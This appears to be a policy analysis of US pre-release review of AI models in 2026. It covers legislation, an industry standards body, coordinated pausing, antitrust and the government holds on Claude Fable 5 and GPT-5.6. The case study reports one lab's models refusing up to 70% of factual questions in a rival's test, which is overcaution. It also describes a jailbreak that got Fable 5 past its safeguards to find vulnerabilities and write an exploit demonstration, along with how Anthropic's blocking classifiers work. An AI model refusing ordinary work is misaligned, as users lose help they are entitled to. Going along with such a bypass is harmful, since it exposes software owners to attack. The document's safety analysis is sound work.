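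The closest precedent is the US government's treatment of strong encryption software, which it classed as a weapon for export purposes in the early 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, online. According to the news outlet SAN (2026), the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, or face civil and criminal penalties. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer code is speech. President Clinton then moved most commercial encryption to a list with far looser controls. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the restrictions on publishing unconstitutional.

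The court withdrew its 1999 opinion in Bernstein's case so that more judges could rehear it. Regulators loosened the rules again before the rehearing, and the lawsuit ended a few years later on procedural grounds. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the opinion does not bind any court today.

Model weights may also be less like speech than Snuffle was. Cryptographers read each other's source code to learn how an algorithm works. Mark and Scher point out that the appeals court did not extend its reasoning to object code, the translated version that only a machine reads. Weights are billions of numbers that control what a computer does, and nobody can learn an argument by reading them. Mark and Scher therefore expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but not weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor cited by SAN, also sees no reason to protect the distribution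 of weights automatically. Developers have a stronger argument based on their users' speech. Mark and Scher think text written with a model's help is probably protected, and an approval rule would keep many writers from a tool they want to use.

Even if a court decided that release was speech, an approval requirement could survive. The Supreme Court has let officials screen material before publication under strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, it required a short, definite time limit, a quick court decision, and the burden of proof on the censor. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat restrictions on releasing weights or selling access as this kind of administrative restraint. They contrast it with classifying AI research as secret, a classic prior restraint that would require the government to show that the research posed a direct,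 immediate and irreparable threat.

If these safeguards apply, a deadline makes a review requirement easier to defend in court as well as more convenient for developers. The American AI Security Act limits the review to 60 days and lets the developer proceed if the NSA is late, which is close to what the Court asked for in 1965. The bill would be legally safer if developers could quickly challenge a recommendation before a judge. OpenAI's plan hardly restrains publication. An approval rule with no time limit would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. So would tests of a model's opinions like those of China's CAC, because the reviewer would be judging what the model says rather than its ability to break into a network.

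The Sanders–Casar bill is harder to classify because it mainly forbids building a system, which courts may see as regulating conduct rather than speech. If courts did treat releasing a model as speech, a pause with no end date would be the hardest of the four designs to defend.

No court has yet ruled on any of this for AI. The lawsuit over the June directive against Anthropic's models concerned what export law covers and did not raise the First Amendment. In the company's separate case against the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction after finding that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that officials had retaliated against it for its speech, according to SAN. That ruling is relevant to Castro's worry about political revenge because it shows that a company can win in court against officials who punish it, but it does not establish a right to release a model.

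Mark and Scher see a larger obstacle in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A president probably could not build a universal approval system from existing statutes, so its prospects depend on Congress.

### Congress after the November elections

None of these bills came close to passing before the elections. The House Science Committee approved 11 AI bills in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As of 14 September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on developers, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled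 (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz blocked Warner's bill the same day.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and from January they will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure combines worries about electricity bills with worries about dangerous models, so it is weak evidence of demand for release reviews. An AP-NORC poll in September is more relevant. It found that 64% of adults thought AI had developed too fast, though it doesn't show which rule they would support.

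The Democratic majorities are too small to pass a law that Trump opposes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would then need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax, and he encourages companies to police themselves.

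AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that Democrats also had no consensus in early December on what a final bill should include. The leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, and some members wanted companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. Approval before release was not on that list. Members had not decided whether federal law should override state laws or whether the Senate needs a new committee on AI. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel that would take over part of their work.

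More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills. But bipartisan drafting is already proving difficult. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would cancel only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not accepted the changes. Sanders was still pressing for his ban and told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency.

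Gottheimer's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and he would have to introduce it again. It may be the easiest of the compulsory reviews to revive, because it has a Republican co-sponsor and already includes a deadline, which is an opponent's main demand. Warner may chair the Intelligence Committee in the next Congress, which would give him more control over his own version. Before then, the AI legislation with the best chance of passing concerns chip exports to China, which members of both parties want to add to the annual defence bill.

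## Approval by competitors and industry bodies

Government agencies would carry out the compulsory reviews that Congress is considering, but the largest developers have been designing their own review body, which they would fund and help run. A company with a say over a rival's release may gain from a delay even when the model is safe.

### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an American "standards body" to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of FINRA's power comes from the government. Federal law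 requires most brokers to join, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

AI developers would fund the new body, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deceptive behaviour. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests (ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*).

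At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release, much as they can under Trump's June order. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The review window would then become an approval requirement, so it matters a lot who decides that the tests are reliable. If the body itself decides, it will be judging whether to expand its own powers. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it discovered major risks, a power that would extend well beyond releases.

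The rules would apply to any model that reached the frontier on a set of benchmarks, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Exclusion from the US market would threaten developers that publish their weights much less than those that sell access there.

Rival executives mostly liked the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported it, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a government agency closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

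Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, the White House began reviewing a similar plan and drafted an order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), which cites an article in The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

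In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027, without government oversight. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. Some members of the working group also wanted SAFA to run tests, because they doubted that CAISI had the resources.

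SAFA would be funded by industry, as FINRA is, but it would have no equivalent of the SEC, so nobody outside the industry would have to approve its rules or hear an appeal from a developer that thought them unfair. This matters less while SAFA only publishes standards, but its power could grow without any new law. The White House accord commits six companies to hiring outside auditors, and if customers or insurers come to insist on auditors that SAFA has certified, a developer that SAFA treats badly will have trouble selling its model.

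### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had worked out a more demanding form of cooperation three years earlier. In Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), one model's failure in a danger test stops work at several companies. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
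2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any that are already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under the supervision of a third party.
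5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

A coordinated pause extends a targeted hold to similar models from other developers. Suppose five developers each have a model ready to release, one model fails its evaluation, and the investigation takes 60 days. Holding only the failed model causes 60 days of delay, while a coordinated pause causes 300 in total if the other four models count as similar. The total delay therefore depends on the definition of "similar", which Alaga and Schuett leave for later research. They also leave open how much danger should count as a failure, though they want the threshold to be very high because a pause is so intrusive.

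Alaga and Schuett compare four ways to run a coordinated pause among AI developers. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, give one auditor the right to test all their models and call a pause, or act under a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. A contract would be harder to enforce, since a developer could pay the penalty and carry on.

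Alaga and Schuett also name antitrust law as a main obstacle. Some scholars and practitioners told them that such cooperation would break American and European competition rules. Alaga and Schuett stress that they are not antitrust experts, but they expect that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the problem. They see more risk in letting developers vote on when everyone may resume. They suggest that companies get a legal opinion, and note that governments have exempted other industries from antitrust law on matters of public importance.

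Developers have since tried parts of the scheme. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. The exercise showed that a rival can find faults worth knowing about, but every model tested was already on sale, so neither company's findings could delay the other's launch.

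In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace the development of frontier models, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours. OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### When a shared delay helps both companies

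The main argument for such cooperation is that competition punishes care. Suppose two companies, A and B, have equally good models ready. Each can release now or spend 60 days on further tests that would remove the danger. The following numbers are invented, and the units could be tens of millions of dollars:

- The market is worth 100, and the companies split it equally if they launch together.
- A company that launches alone gets 70 and leaves its rival 30.
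- Waiting costs a company 5 in lost sales.
- Each untested model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. An accident costs the company responsible 150 and its rival 100, because customers and politicians turn against the whole industry. The expected losses are therefore 15 and 10.

| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | A gets 25, B gets 25 | A gets 55, B gets 15 |
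| **A waits** | A gets 15, B gets 55 | A gets 45, B gets 45 |

Whatever B does, A earns 10 more by releasing now, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release and earn 25 each, although they would have earned 45 each if both had waited. Neither can earn the 45 by waiting alone, because it would lose the market to its rival. A rule or agreement that binds both to wait would make both richer and their customers safer.

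With the other numbers unchanged, a shared delay benefits the companies once the chance of an accident exceeds 2%. Above about 17%, each company would choose to wait even if its rival launched, so they would not need an agreement. A binding agreement is therefore useful only between those figures. Below 2%, a fixed waiting period makes both companies worse off and keeps customers waiting for nothing, so the argument supports evidence-based delays much more strongly than delays for every model.

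Companies also may not agree to delay when the public would want them to. Suppose an accident would also cost outsiders 1,000. At a 1% risk, the two companies together gain 5 by releasing now, so left to themselves they would release, even though the expected loss to everyone else from two untested models is 20.

The companies may also agree to a delay that protects nobody. Suppose both models are harmless, but a slower schedule saves each company 10 because it can put off an expensive training run. Each company then gets 55 if both wait and 50 if both release. If they wait, customers lose 120 release-days and get no extra safety. To outsiders, this agreement would look much like the one that prevented accidents, so the companies' support for a shared delay is poor evidence that anyone needs it.

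### A rival's veto

Neither Hassabis nor Amodei proposed giving one developer a formal veto over another's release, and neither SAFA's reported functions nor the main bills in Congress include one. Alaga and Schuett consider the closest arrangement, a contract under which developers collectively decide when a paused company may resume. A veto is an extreme case, but it is useful to examine because any arrangement that gives rivals influence has some of the same problem.

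Suppose developer A's model is ready and harmless, while developer B's will take another 60 days. If A launches now, it gets 70 of a market worth 100 and B gets 30. If B can block A until its own model is ready, each gets 50, so B gains 20. B would gain slightly more by blocking a dangerous model, because it would also avoid the fallout from an accident. B therefore refuses in either case, and the public cannot infer from its refusal whether A's model is dangerous. Alaga and Schuett describe a similar problem where several auditors can each call a pause, since a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger one to catch up.

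If two companies at the same stage need each other's approval, they will be tempted to trade approvals. Giving competitors a veto could therefore let dangerous releases through when the companies are level, and delay safe ones when one company is behind.

Supporters of peer review can argue that few people outside the developers know enough to test a frontier model. That is a good reason to seek evidence from rivals, but rivals can supply it without deciding whether a model is released. Experts are lukewarm even about that role. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, scrutiny of one laboratory by another was among the least popular ideas, with an average score of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents from laboratories gave it 1.2 on average and academics gave it 0.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

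### Antitrust limits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a standard example. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver.

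On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which lowers the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want triple damages and a court order to stop the conduct. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no leaked documents in the complaint, which relies on press reports and the executives' public statements. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety worries are fake.

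The plaintiffs do not need to prove that anyone was insincere, because an agreement can restrain trade even if the people who made it were sincere. Their harder task is to show that a few approving posts amount to an agreement, since companies may lawfully say they favour caution and then each decide for themselves.

Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a real agreement. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output. He thinks the law protects them as restraints necessary to a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented the project as joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases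 as a side effect.

Carmakers that had cooperated on cleaner exhaust systems later agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. An AI standards body could do similar damage if its members did no more than its minimum standard required.

Competition officials have mostly rejected the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation plus an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Officials have pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the statement covers technical information and does not settle whether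 competitors may coordinate their pace or release dates.

Rivals can therefore exchange test results and warn each other about an attack with little legal risk, which covers the part of step 3 in which developers learn of a failure. The joint pause that follows is much harder to defend legally. A shared auditor probably helps, but passing an agreement through an intermediary does not by itself make it lawful if the companies all know that the others will stop too.

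AI companies continued to seek an antitrust exemption. Senators had sought to attach one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Congress could solve the problem in the two-company example more simply by imposing the delay by statute, because both companies would then be obeying the law and would need no agreement with each other.

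### Evidence from certificate-of-need laws

American states have long tested a compromise in health care, where competitors may object to a project but an official decides. Under a certificate-of-need law, anyone who wants to open a hospital, add beds or buy certain expensive equipment must first convince a state agency that the community needs it. New York passed the first such law in 1964. In 1974 Congress pushed other states to follow. It dropped that policy in the 1980s, but most states still have some version of the law.

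Existing providers can usually oppose an application. When Dipendra Tiwari and a partner tried to open a home nursing agency for Nepali speakers in Louisville, Kentucky, Baptist Health, a large hospital system, objected and the state rejected their application. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2022, although the judges openly expressed doubts about the policy.

Competitors can also use the right to object as a bargaining tool. In a 2008 joint statement, the Justice Department and the FTC described a case from Charleston, West Virginia. One hospital used the threat of an objection, which would have brought cost and delay, to persuade another not to seek permission for a heart surgery programme at a site that would have served the city well.

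Supporters of certificate-of-need laws say they improve care by concentrating difficult operations in fewer, more experienced hospitals. Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) found support for this in the records of 911,407 Medicare patients who had heart bypass surgery between 1994 and 1999. In states without the laws, 5.1% of patients died, compared with 4.4% in states that had them throughout. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the odds of death were still 22% higher in states without the laws. Hospitals in states with the laws also averaged 191 of these operations a year, compared with 104 in states without them.

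That study compared different states, and states that keep such laws may differ in other ways that affect survival. Ho, Ku-Goto and Jollis (2009) used a better design, following states over time and comparing those that dropped the requirement for heart procedures with those that kept it. They did not find the supposed safety benefit. After repeal, more hospitals offered bypass surgery and each did fewer operations, but deaths fell for a while relative to the other states.

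The effects on entry are clearer, though the loss is not always large. Stratmann and Koopman (2016), writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, found that states with the laws had about 30% fewer hospitals per head, but this comparison has the same weakness as the 2002 mortality study. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010) found that after Pennsylvania ended its requirement in 1996, new heart surgery programmes opened and more patients went to better surgeons, but the programmes cost so much to set up that the overall gain was close to zero. Conover and Bailey (2020) reviewed 90 studies and judged the evidence on spending, quality and access inconclusive, though they estimated that the laws' costs exceeded their benefits.

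Certificate-of-need laws were meant to control costs, so they are weak evidence about whether safety review works, but they show how incumbents behave once they have a formal role. "Need" is also a vaguer test than danger, so a competitor can argue that there are enough hospitals already. A release rule could avoid much of the trouble by limiting rivals to evidence of a specific danger, such as a reproducible attack, and by not extending the reviewer's deadline when they object. The Charleston threat worked because an objection would have taken time to resolve.

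### Fixed costs and incumbents

Lyons's objection that licensing favours large companies applies even when no rival influences the review. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, 2% for one that earns $500 million, and half for a start-up that earns $20 million. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* applies this argument to the White House accord, whose signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress turned the accord into law, they would already comply, while developers of open-weight models would have to build all of it. The blog presents this advantage as the purpose of the companies' safety campaign, which is harder to establish than the effect. Evidence from medical devices, where lighter regulation helped small and inexperienced companies most, suggests that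 the effect can be substantial.

Regulators' usual way to spare small developers the cost of compliance is to set thresholds. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue topped $500 million or its AI research budget topped $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt. But a company that crossed the thresholds would face the full cost at once, and a small developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would escape review.

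Hassabis's benchmark test would cover that developer, but the developer would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor to the companies funding the body. SAFA would also write the benchmarks used to decide who counts as a frontier developer, and it was not planning to include Meta or most open-weight developers in its first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry already worried that they would have little say in the standards.

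Charging for review in proportion to revenue would remove part of small developers' disadvantage, since the largest companies would pay for most of the testing. As a partial precedent, the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application. But the company still has to pay for its trials, which cost far more than the fee, and a small AI developer would likewise have to pay for its own security, record-keeping and safety staff.

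## Government intervention without written rules: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, a warning from Amazon led the Commerce Department to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Amazon builds its own models and is a major investor in Anthropic, but American law gives no company a veto over a rival's model. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Both interventions were targeted holds, since officials named particular models and cited a danger in them. Neither followed a written procedure, although the first came only ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary review.

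### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

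Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying reporting by The Information, adds that the company had reportedly worked with the government beforehand to look for security flaws.

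On Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials on another subject, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that his team had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, according to Fortune (2026), but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of other developers. Amazon gave the administration its report that night. The Decoder reported that executives from other technology companies also raised concerns.

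On Friday Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not mentioned a national security threat before. By that evening the Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Because the ban took effect at once and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

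The government relented in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

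The Commerce Department did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the department privately notify a company by letter that it needs an export licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers. It had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a product that no export rule had covered before. If Just Security is right about the statute, the order also fit it poorly, because Amazon's report concerned ordinary software flaws.

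Anthropic had no obvious place to appeal because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Instead, a customer sued the government on 23 June. The customer was Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little for the court to stop.

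### What Amazon had found

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

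On this evidence, attackers could have got elsewhere anything the hold kept from them. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong incentive to play down the flaw. Its account has some outside support, though. Cybersecurity experts later disputed Amazon's alarm, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

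A real bypass of the safeguards can still do little harm. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block the model when a request or an answer looks like dangerous hacking. It deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only harmless tasks within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

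Officials could hardly have been sure of this on 12 June, so a brief hold was defensible. Suppose, for illustration, that an undetected universal jailbreak would do 1,000 units of harm and that each day without the model does users one unit of harm. By the rule for false holds and missed dangers, a two-day hold is worthwhile if the chance of such a jailbreak is above about 0.2%, and an 18-day hold if it is above about 1.8%. A longer hold therefore needs a stronger case, but the tests that Anthropic describes made the case weaker.

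The company trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the episode still inconvenienced users after access returned.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman had met White House officials in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect that officials would have to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

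Two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one that handles science and technology policy. On 24 June Altman told his staff about it, and he also spoke to Lutnick, who warned OpenAI not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off. In a memo to employees, Altman wrote that he had told the government "this is not our preferred long term model". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

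A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, a term that nobody defined. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly supports the comparison. Sol, the flagship version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing only about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an attack without putting together a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level of its own safety framework.

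On Friday 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies. Its executives could not explain how officials chose them. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. The executives also said that the voluntary framework promised in Trump's order did not exist yet.

The preview ended after CAISI had done more testing and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026). He also called the government's technical abilities impressive.

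No one identified a legal basis for this hold. A White House official told Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Officially, then, the government had made no decision that OpenAI could appeal.

### What the holds cost

Fable 5 was off the market for 18 full days, from 13 to 30 June. Roughly 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 13 days, and Anthropic's other partners went without it for at least 18. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, from 26 June to 8 July. The request covered all three versions: Sol, the mid-range Terra and the cheap, fast Luna.

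| Model | Days | Release-days if each version counts | Release-days if each family counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 18 | 18 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 13 each | 39 | 13 |
| **Total** | | **75** | **31** |

OpenAI might have delayed the full release for some of the 13 days even without the request. Altman said on social media that the company had planned an open launch, but in its announcement the company also cited its own uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. The total also counts a day lost to a vetted partner the same as a day lost to the whole public, so it measures the length of the delays better than the damage they caused.

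Neither company gave a figure for lost sales in its announcement. The clearest evidence of harm to a customer is Legion's lawsuit, which called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A plaintiff seeking an urgent court order has to describe the harm in such terms, so the claim needs some discounting. The Next Web (2026) reports more concretely that Legion's development team could no longer do its job. Legion had built its work around a model that became unavailable overnight, whereas most of OpenAI's customers had not started using GPT-5.6, so a day without it probably harmed them less.

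Customers did lose the savings from switching to Terra, which OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost. A firm that spent $100,000 a month on GPT-5.5 and wanted to move all its work to Terra on launch day would have lost about $22,000 by waiting 13 days. It is harder to see what the wait prevented, since customers could already buy a model about as good. But OpenAI found that all three versions became much better at hacking tasks when they had more time to reason, so officials may have had some reason to include the smaller ones.

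The ban also cut off the partners who used Mythos 5 defensively, to find weaknesses in important software. They lost access for about two weeks, or longer if they were foreign, so the ban gave them no head start over attackers. The wait for GPT-5.6 was better in this respect because about 20 approved companies had access during it, although no published rule required them to be defenders.

Basing the ban on nationality also caused problems outside the United States. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still negotiating access for its remaining Glasswing partners, including international ones. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality. With Fable 5 available again, a foreign company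 that builds a product on an American model still has to allow for losing access to it within hours.

### De facto licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the most detailed case that these events amounted to licensing. Conner argues that the steps together created a licence, though no single one did, because officials were deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. After 12 June, every developer knew what could happen if the government objected to a launch. Conner does not think OpenAI's consent two weeks later was truly voluntary.

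The White House rejected this description. The official who spoke to Axios said of GPT-5.6 that "No such permission is required or granted", and pointed out that the June order bars mandatory approval. The Straits Times' *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making ‘many changes’*, a report by the news agency AFP, attributed the denial to the White House's wariness of seeming to favour regulation.

The denial is literally right about GPT-5.6, as OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without breaking any known rule. It doesn't hold for Fable 5, because Anthropic needed the government's permission to serve foreigners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The two cases are also hard to separate, because a request from officials who have just shut down a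 competitor's product carries more weight than the same request a month earlier, whatever the officials intend.

Conner's label still overstates how settled the arrangement was. A licensing system covers a known class of products and applies to all of them, while in June officials improvised for each model. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described this more accurately as "shadow AI policy", meaning case-by-case interventions without clear rules. That can be worse for a developer than licensing, because a licence applicant at least knows what to submit and to whom.

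In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected more to the government's method than to its caution. He was glad that the government had stopped ignoring the danger, though he faulted it for failing for years to build the capacity to handle it. But he called opaque, politicised decisions from the White House "maximally Not The Way". He also argued that the hold was not a victory for safety, because OpenAI would keep developing its next model at the same speed.

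thezvi reckoned that the first few weeks of review cost little, because developers need time before a launch anyway. He put the American lead over Chinese models at about nine months, so a two-month delay for every release would leave seven. A commentator he quotes, Andrew Curran, feared that the gap between what companies have internally and what the public gets would widen steadily. That would happen only if reviews kept getting longer, because a constant delay leaves the public a constant distance behind.

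### Discretion and political leverage

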